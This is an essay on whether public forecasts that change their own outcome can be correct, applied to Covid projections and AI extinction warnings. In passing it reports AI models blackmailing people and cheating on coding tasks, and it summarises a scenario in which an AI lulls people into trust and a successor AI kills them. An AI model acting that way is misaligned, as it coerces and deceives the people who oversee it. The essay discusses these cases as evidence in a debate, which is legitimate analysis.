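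Later that month, Neil Ferguson told Parliament that deaths would probably stay below 20,000 under a lockdown. When some people took this as a retreat, he replied that the larger figure of 510,000 had not changed and applied only if nobody acted (The Washington Times, 2020). National Review and The Ferret's *Fact check* defended him on the same grounds, but critics continued to treat the figure as a prediction. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* quotes the words "we would predict" against *Report 9*, but the same sentence in the report limits them to "an unmitigated epidemic". In Full Fact's *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic*, the modeller Thomas House complained that the media describe every scenario as a prediction, when modellers cannot know what politicians will decide.

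Britain tested the forecast for lockdown, which was too low, and not the forecast that critics attacked as too high. Ferguson and colleagues' estimates for the strictest policies ran from 5,600 to 48,000 deaths, with a best estimate of 20,000, according to *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities*. The official count passed 40,000 in June 2020. *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0*, a separate modelling paper, had projected 44,000 to 51,000 deaths by the middle of that month.

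The critics have a better argument, based on countries that did less. The Daily Economy's *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew*, from a think tank that opposed lockdowns, points out that Ferguson's team projected up to 90,157 deaths in Sweden if the country did nothing. Sweden never imposed a full lockdown and had a small fraction of that many deaths. *Imperial College Predicted Catastrophe in Every Country on Earth*, from the same outlet, adds that after a year no country had come near its projection for an unmitigated epidemic.

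This doesn't refute the projections, because Swedes also changed their behavior, as did people nearly everywhere else. But it does show that the projections were a poor baseline for judging lockdowns. Governments needed to know how many people would die if citizens took precautions voluntarily, and the 510,000 figure is not an estimate of that. Later claims about lives saved have the same problem. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (NIHR Imperial BRC, 2020) estimates that lockdown had saved 470,000 lives in the UK by early May. If many people would have stayed at home anyway, lockdown accounts for only some of those lives.

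An AI researcher could make a similar mistake after a halt by comparing the halt with a world in which companies took no care. Yudkowsky and Soares's condition is better in this respect because it describes what companies are trying to do now.

### Whether a conditional warning can be wrong

A halt can't refute a warning that is worded conditionally, which may seem too convenient. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that if Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". (The three founded Mechanize, an AI company that critics accuse of adding to the danger.) They note that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behavior is weak evidence, since developers trained the models to seem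 friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of secretly being a poisoner.

Critics are right to ask for predictions about existing systems, but a claim that nobody has tested directly can still be testable. A chemist can find out whether a vial contains poison without anyone drinking it. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, Yudkowsky compares the inevitability of extinction to the laws of physics, and physicists can learn how a boulder will fall by dropping smaller rocks. Scientists who doubted the Covid projections didn't need to let an epidemic run unchecked to test them. In the interview *Professor Sunetra Gupta*, the epidemiologist disputes the assumed fatality rate of about 1%, which researchers can check by comparing deaths with antibody tests.

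The AI warning also depends on assumptions that people can examine separately. One is that training gives AI systems aims their makers did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of bad behavior as evidence, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If such behavior supports their theory, its absence has to count against it, at least a little. Suppose their theory gives an 80% chance of serious misbehavior in a new test, and a rival theory gives 40%. Someone who considers the two theories equally likely before the test should give theirs a 67% probability if the misbehavior appears and 25% if it doesn't. The warning would therefore become less credible if more capable models kept behaving as intended in situations unlike their training, even when their inputs suggested that nobody was watching.

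Barnett and colleagues argue that the six examples support the opposite conclusion, because blackmail and cheating are human behaviors, not alien ones. They make the same point about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler", since Hitler was human. This may be a fair criticism of the word "alien", but a superintelligence with Hitler's motives would not be much safer than one with alien motives. Their stronger point is that such behavior is rare.

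Another assumption is that developers get only one try, because lessons from weak systems will not carry over to one that can defeat everyone. Barnett and colleagues instead expect many intermediate stages, with systems comparable to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. It would be evidence against the book if corrections made to one generation of models kept working in the next, including in models that can resist their developers in some settings, and evidence for it if those corrections repeatedly failed as models improved.

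If Nathan Lambert is right that self-improvement will run into bottlenecks, superintelligence may arrive much later or never. That would lower the chance of extinction, but it wouldn't count against the conditional warning, because it wouldn't show that superintelligence would be safe.

The hardest assumption to test is the last one, that a superintelligence with unintended aims would kill everyone. Experiments can show whether current models pursue such aims, but they reveal little about what a superintelligence would do with people who could no longer threaten it. Lifland thinks it might keep them alive because it cared about them very slightly or was trading with distant aliens who did. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to use up the Earth's resources and wipe out humanity in the process.

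## Whether a public forecast can allow for its own effect

An unconditional forecast of extinction has to allow for everything people might do to prevent it, including what they do because they read the forecast. That looks circular. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 90%, but works out that publishing this figure would alarm governments enough to bring the risk down to 54%. The forecaster could publish 54% instead, but governments would then be less alarmed and do less, so 54% would be too low.

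The economist Oskar Morgenstern described this regress in 1928 and concluded that nobody could forecast an economy with theory and statistics alone. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he held that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it predicted. "Performative prediction" is the machine-learning term for a prediction that influences what it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic service predicts light traffic on a route, and drivers then switch to that route and fill it.

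### The theorem of 1954

*The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), and a paper from the same year by the social scientist Herbert Simon showed that Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. They distinguished a private prediction, which cannot affect anything because the forecaster keeps it secret, from a public one. They assumed the forecaster could get the private prediction right, and asked whether some public prediction would also be right after people had responded to it.

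Simon asked the same question about elections, where a forecast can help the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). Suppose that 60% of voters would choose a candidate if nobody published a forecast, and that the candidate loses a quarter of a point for every point by which the published figure exceeds 50%. An analyst who publishes 60% will be wrong, because the candidate then gets 57.5%. The correct figure to publish is 58%, which lowers the candidate's share by two points, to 58%. If there is a bandwagon effect instead, and the candidate gains a fifth of a point for every point above 50%, the correct figure is 62.5%.

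The general result uses a response function, f, where f(r) is the value that occurs after the forecaster announces r. It assumes that the quantity has a lowest and a highest possible value, as a probability does (0 and 1), and that f is continuous, which means roughly that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the result jump. If both assumptions hold, there is at least one announcement for which f(r) = r. This is a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people have responded to it.

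The proof applies a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which is hard to prove in many dimensions but easy in the one dimension Simon uses. The function f can be graphed in a square, with the announced value along the bottom and the resulting value up the side. The two values are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The graph of f is an unbroken line that runs from the left side of the square to the right and stays inside it. The line starts on or above the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at the bottom of the square, and ends on or below it, because the diagonal ends at the top. The line must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the announced value at that point is a correct public forecast.

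Roger Buck, the philosopher who used the wheat example, took the theorem to be about a series of corrections, and thought a correct public forecast was possible provided that the forecaster's successive adjustments converged on some value. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied that this was an "admittedly tempting mistake". A forecaster who knows f can solve f(r) = r privately and publish once, without first publishing a series of wrong forecasts.

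### A forecast of extinction that stays correct

The same method works for an AI warning if we invent some figures. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.9 without a halt and 0.1 with one, since a halt might break down or miss a secret project. Suppose also that announcing a risk of r makes a halt happen with probability 0.5r, so a more alarming figure makes a halt more likely, but even an announcement of certain doom produces one only half the time. The risk after the announcement is then:

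f(r) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.5r) + 0.1 × 0.5r = 0.9 − 0.4r

To find the fixed point, set r = 0.9 − 0.4r, which gives 1.4r = 0.9 and r ≈ 0.643.

| Announced risk | Chance of a halt | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| none (forecast kept private) | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.684 |
| 0.643 | 0.321 | 0.643 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The regress from the start of this section is harmless here because the corrections converge. A forecaster who starts at 0.9 and keeps correcting gets 0.54, then 0.684, 0.626 and 0.649, and approaches 0.643.

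The forecaster's private figure of 0.9 is the risk if the forecaster keeps quiet, and the public figure of 0.643 is the risk if the forecaster announces 0.643, so both are correct. A gap between what AI researchers say in private and in public, which Jacob Coxon alleged, therefore need not be dishonest. This explanation holds only if the researchers had allowed for the effect of speaking and their words could influence governments this much.

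The warning in this example is self-defeating, since it cuts the risk of extinction from 0.9 to 0.643, yet it is also accurate.

### When no number is correct

Now suppose that governments respond all at once. They are certain to impose a halt if the announced risk is 0.7 or more, and certain not to if it is lower. No announcement can then be correct, because any figure below 0.7 leaves the risk at 0.9, and any figure from 0.7 upwards triggers a halt that lowers it to 0.1. In the picture of the square, the line jumps over the diagonal at 0.7 without touching it. The forecaster comes closest by announcing a figure just under 0.7, which is a little more than 0.2 too low and leaves the risk at 0.9.

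This forecaster can still publish two conditional forecasts, 0.9 without a halt and 0.1 with one, but not a single p(doom). The conditional forecasts stay correct whatever governments do.

The example depends on the forecaster knowing exactly where the threshold is. In practice nobody knows how alarming a figure would have to be before governments acted. Suppose the forecaster is sure there is a threshold but thinks it could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, with every value equally likely. Announcing 0.6 would then have a one-in-four chance of reaching it. In that range the chance of a halt is (r − 0.5)/0.4, and the risk, as the forecaster sees it, is:

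f(r) = 0.9 − 0.8 × (r − 0.5)/0.4 = 1.9 − 2r

The jump is now a slope, and there is again a fixed point, at 1.9/3, or about 0.633. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) includes this step in its definition of f, which averages over anything the forecaster is unsure of.

This example also shows why Buck's reading of the theorem was wrong. A forecaster who starts at 0.6 and keeps correcting gets 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, then alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, even though 0.633 is a correct forecast.

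A forecast of 0.633 is correct only in a limited sense, because the threshold for a halt is already fixed at some number the forecaster doesn't know. If the threshold is 0.6, announcing 0.633 causes a halt and the risk is 0.1. If it is 0.8, there is no halt and the risk stays at 0.9. The forecast is right in the same way that 50% is the right chance of heads for a coin that has landed but is still covered. It fits what the forecaster knows, but an official who knew the threshold would give a different number.

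Uncertainty does not always restore a fixed point. If the forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.7, the line has two smaller jumps, and one of them still skips over the diagonal. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

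### Objections to continuity

Critics of the theorem accept the proof but doubt that real response functions are continuous. Harel reviews several of their arguments. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert pointed out in 1982 that votes come in whole numbers. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can be 20% or 30% but never 25%, so the possible results don't form an unbroken line. The cosmologist John D. Barrow likewise wrote in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices."

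Aubert and Barrow are right that the theorem doesn't guarantee an exact forecast of a vote. In a large electorate this hardly matters, because if each extra vote in the forecast shifts the result by at most one vote, some forecast will be right to within a single vote. It matters even less for AI warnings, because although a government either joins a halt or doesn't, the forecast is a probability of extinction, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

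Øfsti and Østerberg, two other critics whom Harel cites, objected that forecasters publish rounded numbers and readers round them further, so people respond to 42.8752% as if it were 43%. This objection does apply to AI, since researchers usually give their p(doom) as something like 10% or 25%. Suppose the forecaster in the first example will publish only multiples of ten. Announcing 60% leaves a risk of 66%, which rounds to 70%, while announcing 70% leaves a risk of 62%, which rounds to 60%. No multiple of ten is correct. But 60% is only six points off, and estimates of AI risk are far too imprecise for six points to matter.

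*The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem* (Henshel, 1995) raises the most serious objection, which is that people's responses may change abruptly. Shops charge $39.99 instead of $40 because they believe that many customers will refuse to pay $40. If they are right, sales drop suddenly at $40 instead of declining smoothly as the price rises. People may respond to probabilities in the same way. Extinction risks of 49% and 51% are almost the same, but a newspaper can describe only the second as "more likely than not", and a minister might find that phrase much harder to ignore.

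A jump like this does not always remove the fixed point. If, in the first example, the chance of a halt jumped by 12.5 percentage points when the announced risk reached 50%, the actual risk would drop there from 0.7 to 0.6. Both values are above the announced 0.5, so the line would still cross the diagonal later, at 0.571. A jump removes the correct forecast only if it is large enough, and in the right place, to carry the line over the diagonal.

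Continuity guarantees that a correct public forecast exists, but one can also exist without continuity. Henshel went too far in suggesting that the theorem might be logically flawless but apply to no cases. Harel concludes more carefully that where continuity fails, each case has to be examined individually, and there may be no correct forecast.

### Reactions that nobody can predict

All of these examples assume that the forecaster can work out how people will react, at least on average, and that people aren't trying to make the forecaster look foolish. Harel calls reactions that meet both conditions *weak*, even when their effects are large. The governments with a threshold of 0.7 react weakly, though they cut the risk by eight-ninths and leave the forecaster with no correct number to publish.

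A reaction is *strong* if nobody could have predicted it and, again, nobody meant it to prove the forecast wrong. In Harel's example, an engineer stops the asteroid with a new invention that the physicist who predicted the impact could not have allowed for. Harel quotes an argument by Frey that innovative reactions are unpredictable by definition, since people would already be using any that they could foresee. Nobody can write down f when the reaction is strong, so Harel concludes that a correct public prediction is never possible in such a case. Harel admits that creativity also spoils predictions that nobody reacts to, but thinks that some inventions would be very unlikely without an alarming forecast to prompt them.

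A reaction is *vicious* if people want the forecast to fail. Grunberg and Modigliani had already seen that a correct forecast is impossible in such cases, which they compared to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show a coin before the other chooses. They thought these cases were unimportant in practice, but Harel is less sure. If a government economist sets the price of wheat by predicting supply and demand, growers who think the price is too low might deliberately grow less than predicted. They would lose money that year, but the shortage would discredit the economist and might persuade the minister to raise the price. Harel suggests that this may cause some of the shortages that often follow price controls, though companies that did this would hide it.

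Wanting to prevent an event is different from wanting a forecaster to be wrong. People who respond to an AI warning want "AI will kill everyone" to be false, but that alone does not make their reaction vicious. Harel's engineer also wants the asteroid to miss, and Harel counts that reaction as strong. The two motives would lead to different responses to a reassuring forecast. If a researcher announced a 10% risk, a government that only wanted to prove the researcher wrong would be glad to raise the risk to 50%, but one that wanted its citizens to live would not.

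A halt would mostly be a weak reaction. Governments already know how to sign treaties, license factories and send inspectors, so a forecaster can estimate how likely they are to do these things. But a warning could also prompt a strong reaction. It might frighten a researcher into inventing a reliable alignment method, or a way for rival countries to check on each other that makes a halt much easier to agree on.

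Harel's conclusion about strong reactions seems too pessimistic for forecasts like these. It fits the flat prediction that an asteroid will hit, but a physicist could instead announce a 95% chance of impact, leaving 5% for an invention nobody can yet describe. An AI forecaster can do the same. Oesterheld and colleagues treat f as the forecaster's beliefs about what will follow each announcement, and a forecaster can have beliefs about whether an invention will come without knowing what it will be. Harel's argument still partly holds, because there is no good way to choose between 5% and 30% for an unknown invention.

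### What a fixed point does not provide

The fixed point in the first example is accurate, but it isn't the safest thing to announce. Announcing 0.643 leaves a risk of 0.643, while announcing 0.9 leaves a risk of 0.54. For a population of 8 billion, the difference comes to about 820 million expected deaths. The theorem guarantees that the forecaster can be right, and in this case being right costs lives. (Someone who cares only about a good score for accuracy may also have reason to depart from the fixed point, as Oesterheld and colleagues show.)

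There may also be more than one fixed point if the forecast is self-fulfilling over part of the range. If higher announcements always lower the risk, there can be only one, because a falling line crosses a rising diagonal only once. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that uses an AI system to predict whether a bank will suffer a run. More readers withdraw their money when a run seems more likely. With the response function they choose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct, so the newspaper could honestly publish any of them, though the bank would much prefer 10%.

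Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Governments considering a halt may be closer to trackers, since each fears being the only one to stop. Suppose each government will join a halt only if it expects the others to, and all of them rely on the same forecast. If the forecaster announces a risk of 0.9, they infer that no halt is coming and keep racing, so the forecast is correct. If the forecaster announces 0.1, they infer that the others are about to stop and stop too, so that forecast is also correct.

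In this case the alarming forecast is the dangerous one, the reverse of the first example. The reassuring forecast works only if governments take it to mean that a halt is coming. If they take it to mean that AI is safe, they have no reason to stop, and they cannot tell from a single unconditional number which meaning is intended.

Finally, the forecaster may not know where the fixed point is. Palacio-Vera notes that finding it requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that public forecasters may never find a correct forecast even if one exists. In the table, the chance of a halt is the announced risk multiplied by the strength of the response, which was 0.5 in the first example. The last column gives the actual risk if the forecaster assumes a strength of 0.5 and announces 0.643, but the real strength is different.

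| Strength of response | Fixed point | Actual risk after announcing 0.643 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone ignores the warning) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.771 |
| 0.5 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.386 |

Two forecasters could agree completely about the danger of superintelligence, yet one could announce a 50% chance of extinction and the other 90%, because only the first expects governments to act on the warning.

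Forecasters and the public can learn from their mistakes about prices. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each failed forecast. If enough of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster does not know how far people believe it. Without these revisions, small errors can persist. Palacio-Vera cites a 1964 result by Rothschild about a market in which farmers plant according to the price they expect. If the public forecast is perfect, the price settles over time, but if the forecast is even slightly off, the price never reaches equilibrium.

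Wheat growers get another harvest the next year. People who forecast extinction can improve their estimate of the chance of a halt by watching how governments respond to each round of warnings, but they can't check the 0.9 this way.

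## Whether a forecaster can believe a warning and hope to make it false

Even when a correct public forecast exists, the person who publishes it may not be able to believe it. A critic could accuse someone who warns of extinction of incoherence, like this:

1. The forecaster sincerely believes that AI will very probably kill everyone.
2. The forecaster publishes this belief in order to prevent those deaths.
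3. The forecaster expects publication to work.
4. If publication works, AI probably won't kill everyone.
5. So the forecaster must think that AI probably won't kill everyone, which contradicts the warning.

Somebody who fits the first four statements has conflicting beliefs, but only because they expect their warning to prevent the disaster. A person can publish a warning in the hope of preventing a disaster without expecting it to work.

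Philosophers usually define hope as wanting something while thinking it possible but not certain. Suppose a surgeon thinks a patient has a 5% chance of surviving with an operation and no chance without it. The surgeon can truthfully tell the family that the patient will probably die, yet still hope the patient lives and operate as carefully as ever, and the patient's survival would not mean that the surgeon had lied.

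The critic's third statement is also ambiguous, because a warning can "work" by lowering the risk a little or by removing most of it. A forecaster who is sure that a warning will lower the risk from 97% to 95% can know beforehand that it is self-defeating and still sincerely announce 95%. Only a forecaster who expects the warning to remove most of the danger would struggle to announce a high risk sincerely.

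### How much success a forecaster can expect

The amount of success that a pessimist can consistently expect has an exact limit. Suppose extinction is certain without a halt and 10% likely with one. If h is the chance that a halt happens for any reason, including the warning, then:

chance of extinction = 1 × (1 − h) + 0.1 × h = 1 − 0.9h

For an unconditional forecast of 95%, 0.9h must equal 0.05, so h, the probability of a halt, is about 5.6%. This is the maximum because it assumes that extinction is certain without a halt. A forecaster who thinks extinction is 98% likely without a halt can give a halt only a 3.4% chance.

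| Unconditional forecast of extinction | Highest chance the forecaster can give a halt |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 11.1% |
| 70% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 55.6% |
| 10% | 100% |

Someone who announces 95% while telling donors that a halt is as likely as not is therefore mistaken, because an even chance of a halt would lower the forecast to 55%. The limit is looser for forecasters who expect a halt to reduce the risk less. If they think a halt would still leave a 50% risk, they could announce 95% and give a halt up to a 10% chance.

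The charge of incoherence could apply only to people who give an unconditional forecast close to 100% and campaign as if they were likely to win. On these assumptions, Evan Hubinger could be almost certain that governments will impose a halt, and the remaining danger would still justify his figure of "more than 10%". Purely conditional warnings also avoid the charge, since they are compatible with any chance of a halt.

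A delay short of a halt could also help. A researcher writing for MIRI recalls Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, saying that he would be much less pessimistic if superintelligence arrived after 2030. For someone with that view, a delay would be a partial success, and the same arithmetic applies. If a delay would lower the risk from 100% to 60%, a forecaster who announces a 95% risk can give a delay at most a 12.5% chance, and only by giving a halt no chance.

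A forecaster can check for this mistake by considering what they expect to believe later. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs, 2008) discusses Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, under which a person's present credence should equal the average of their possible future credences, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a halt by next year. If it happens, their estimate of the chance of extinction will drop to 10%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 100%. The weighted average is 82%, which should be their estimate now.

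The principle has exceptions, because people sometimes expect to change their minds for bad reasons. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, people who had warned about AI lose confidence in 2028 because none of the disasters they predicted has occurred. Even the suspicious ones often relax after long conversations with a charming AI, and its successor kills them in 2030. Someone who expects that future should not treat feeling safe in 2028 as a reason to feel safer today.

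### Why a small chance can be worth acting on

Resigning from a well-paid job or spending years on a campaign could be justified even with only a 5.6% chance of a halt. The decision depends on how much difference the warning makes and what the forecaster gives up to issue it.

Suppose the chance of a halt is 3% if the forecaster keeps quiet and 5.6% if the forecaster publishes. Publishing then lowers the risk of extinction from 97.3% to 95%. For a population of 8 billion, that is about 184 million fewer expected deaths. The forecaster will probably fail to bring about a halt, but people routinely insure their homes against fires whose probability is much lower than the 2.6 percentage points that publishing adds to the chance of a halt.

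The sum gets less convincing as the chance gets smaller. A warning that added one in a million to the chance of a halt would prevent about 7,200 expected deaths, but nobody can estimate an effect that small. The same warning might just as easily reduce the chance of a halt by one in a million, for instance by making its supporters look foolish, and so add about 7,200 expected deaths. A forecaster needs some definite reason to think that a warning will help more than it harms, such as a request for advice from an official.

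A forecaster's p(doom) is a poor guide to how much reason they have to publish a warning. Someone whose warning could cut the risk from 15% to 5% has a better reason to publish than someone whose warning could cut it from 97.3% to 95%.

### The footnote in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his colleagues write in *AI 2027* that their goal is accuracy and that they are not recommending anything. In a footnote, they add that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of fulfilling their own prophecy. They deny doing this and write that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

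Taken literally, that hope was almost certain to come true, because a story with so many details is bound to get some of them wrong. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the team had put the probability of an AI having the particular goals it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. The team presumably hoped to be wrong about the broad outline, in which companies race to superintelligence and nearly everybody dies.

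Lifland and his co-authors denied trying to make the AI 2027 scenario come true, but they did not deny trying to make it false. They wrote in the introduction that they hoped to start a broad conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures", and Lifland said that readers find a scenario more pressing than an abstract argument. So they did want to influence people. That is compatible with aiming for accuracy if they wrote what they believed and left readers to react, but not if they made the story more frightening than what they believed.

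Their account of how they wrote it suggests the former. In the preface to *AI 2027*, they say they repeatedly asked themselves what would happen next, without aiming at any particular ending, and this produced the race ending. They wrote the slowdown ending afterward, and they acknowledge in another footnote that it was harder because this time they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The more alarming half of the scenario is therefore the one they wrote as a plain forecast. We have only their word for this, but somebody exaggerating for effect would have had little reason to include the hopeful half.

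They also did not appear to expect success. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says major government intervention is unlikely before somebody automates the work of an AI research engineer, though the group expects governments to consider extreme measures after that. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Even if he thought catastrophe certain without a halt and 10% likely with one, that figure would imply a one-in-three chance of a halt, so he could coherently believe his warning and still hope for a halt.

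Jessica makes a more practical complaint in *the future is constructed not predicted*, a published conversation about the scenario, asking why the team did not point out where people could intervene if it really wanted to avoid this future. The slowdown ending partly answers this, since the two endings diverge at a committee's vote, but a reader who isn't on the committee learns little about what to do. The conversation also concludes that forecasters' intentions matter because forecasts are hard to evaluate. Knowing those intentions does help us judge whether the forecasters were honest, but not whether AI will kill everyone. A forecaster's estimate of the danger can be accurate or terrible, whether they badly want a halt or have no policy in mind.

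### Predicting and intending

The critic's argument treats the aim of preventing extinction as if it were a prediction that extinction won't happen. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished predictions from expressions of intention in her book *Intention* (1957). "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, and "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention. A speaker supports the prediction with evidence that it will come true, such as nausea, but supports the intention with a reason for wanting to carry it out, such as fine weather. The same sentence can serve either purpose, so a student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be predicting the result or announcing a plan to fail on purpose.

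A person can even intend the opposite of what he predicts. Anscombe describes a man who is as certain as he could be that he will break down under torture, yet is determined not to. He can hold both attitudes without confusion because his certainty is about what usually happens to people in his position, while his determination is about what he will try to do.

Some philosophers think that a person can't intend to do something without believing that they will do it. That view doesn't revive the critic's argument, because a forecaster need not intend to cause a halt. The forecaster can intend to publish, believe that they will publish, and hope that governments then impose a halt. Donald Davidson also offers a counterexample to the view, in which a man presses hard with his pen to make ten legible carbon copies. The man isn't confident that the tenth will be legible, but if it is, he made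 it intentionally.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people can assign probabilities to their own choices at all. Isaac Levi argued that people cannot do so while they are still deciding, and summed up his view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Suppose you are deciding whether to resign and somebody offers you a bet on it. You can win whichever side you take by acting accordingly, so the odds you would accept don't measure any belief about what you will do. Levi also thought that if you were certain you would not resign, resigning would no longer be one of your options.

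His critics, including Wlodek Rabinowicz, James Joyce and Alan Hájek, hold that people can predict their own choices while making them. Everyday life seems to support them. A smoker deciding whether to quit may know from experience that they probably won't. The bet shows only that offering someone money can change what they do, so it is a bad way to measure their beliefs. Levi's view also has the awkward consequence that if I have no credence about whether I will resign, I can't have one about anything that depends on it, such as who will have my job next year.

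The dispute makes little difference to a forecaster deciding whether to publish. If Levi is right, the forecaster has no single p(doom) before deciding, only one estimate of the risk if they publish and another if they don't. But the forecaster needs only those two estimates to decide, and both sides agree that people can have them. After the decision, the forecaster can combine the estimate for publishing with ordinary predictions about how governments will respond. Levi's argument doesn't apply to those predictions, because the forecaster doesn't make governments' choices.

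It matters more to the people who receive the warning. If a forecaster tells an American president that the unconditional chance of extinction is 95%, that number depends partly on a prediction that the president will probably not secure a halt. A president who concludes from it that a halt is hopeless has used a forecast of their own inaction as a reason not to act. They should instead ask what the risk would be with a halt and without one. This advice holds on both Levi's view and his critics', because even a president who can predict their own choice shouldn't base it on that prediction.

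Berislav Marušić goes further in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He considers people who promise or resolve to do something difficult, such as staying married for life, when statistics suggest they may well fail. He argues that if doing it is up to them and they have good enough reasons, they can rationally believe they will do it, even though a neutral observer with the same evidence would doubt it. He thinks people who treat their own future conduct purely as something to observe are evading responsibility for it.

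When AI company employees who build these systems forecast that the AI race will continue, they are partly forecasting their own actions. No individual employee can end the race, but the leaders of the largest companies have much more control over it than their predictions tend to suggest.

However, Marušić's argument does not justify a campaigner's optimism about an enforced international halt. It applies only to actions that are up to the person who resolves to do them, and a halt is not up to any single forecaster. A forecaster can resolve to keep campaigning for ten years and believe that they will, despite knowing how many campaigners give up, but they still have to estimate the chance of a halt from the evidence. Even for governments the argument has limits, because other people rely on their promises. A country deciding whether to stop its own AI program would want to know how often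 its rivals had kept earlier treaties, because their sincere resolve would not be enough.

### Beliefs that change what they are about

The cases so far involve published warnings, where the forecaster's belief has no effect on the risk unless somebody hears about it. Philosophers have also studied beliefs that affect events directly, and these come closer to making a sincere warning impossible.

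In a 2013 paper, Hilary Greaves describes Alice, who hopes for a promotion. Her boss is insecure and prefers employees who lack confidence, and Alice can't hide what she thinks. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. If she is 90% confident, her chance is 10%, and if she then becomes 10% confident, her chance rises to 90%. The only credence she can hold without undermining it is 50%.

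An AI researcher could be in a milder version of Alice's position if they work harder on alignment the more dangerous they think AI is, and are good enough for the extra work to reduce the risk. Suppose that when their credence in extinction is c, the risk is 0.9 − 0.4c, the formula used earlier for a public announcement. As before, the only credence that equals the risk it produces is 64.3%. The researcher could sincerely believe that extinction is more likely than not while knowing that this belief makes it less likely.

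The rule that people should choose whatever beliefs will turn out most accurate gives the right answer for Alice but the wrong one in another of Greaves's cases. The rule is a natural extension of epistemic utility theory, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains, assesses possible states of belief in much the same way that decision theory assesses possible actions.

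Emily can plainly see a child in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is Emily's credence that the first child is there. If she is certain of what she sees, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, so her best credence for each is 0.5. Measured by the squared distance between her credence and the truth, her expected error is 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in total. If she could convince herself that there was no child in front of her, all ten would come out, and she could predict this perfectly. Her total error would then be only 1, from her false belief about the first child.

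Joyce replies in a 2018 chapter that a credence is an estimate of the truth, not an act that people should choose for its consequences. A rational person holds the credence that their evidence supports, including any evidence about what holding it will do. So Alice should be 50% confident, and Emily should believe that she sees a child. This seems right, and it means that AI researchers shouldn't adopt a credence because it would motivate them. If a credence of 99% would make a researcher work hardest, that is a reason to want the belief, or perhaps to find another source of motivation, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 99%.

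In some cases no credence is stable. In 2013 Michael Caie discussed a sentence that is true if a certain person's credence in it is below 50% and false otherwise. That person's total error is smallest if they give the sentence a credence of 50% and its denial a credence of 100%. The sentence is then false, so the errors are 0.25 and 0. Credences of 50% in each would add up to 100%, but the total error would be 0.5. Caie concluded that it can be rational to have credences that break the laws of probability. One could equally conclude, with Joyce, that minimizing error in this way is the wrong test.

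Caie's sentence resembles the case in which governments impose a halt if the announced risk is 70% or more and otherwise do nothing. No public forecast is correct in that case, but the forecaster can still have a stable private belief, because governments respond only to the announcement. A forecaster who announces 69% should privately believe that the risk is 90%, and one who announces 70% should believe that it is 10%. Forecasters would face Caie's problem only if governments responded to the belief itself.

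Experience can create a similar difficulty. Imagine a forecaster who has confidently predicted five disasters, each of which people prevented because the warning frightened them. The forecaster now feels equally confident about AI. *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga 2005) distinguishes between judgment that is unreliable, meaning that it doesn't track the truth very well, and judgment that is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong. Most doubts about p(doom) figures are about unreliability, since nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, and the sensible response is to be less confident. But a forecaster whose confident warnings always prevent what they predict looks anti-reliable.

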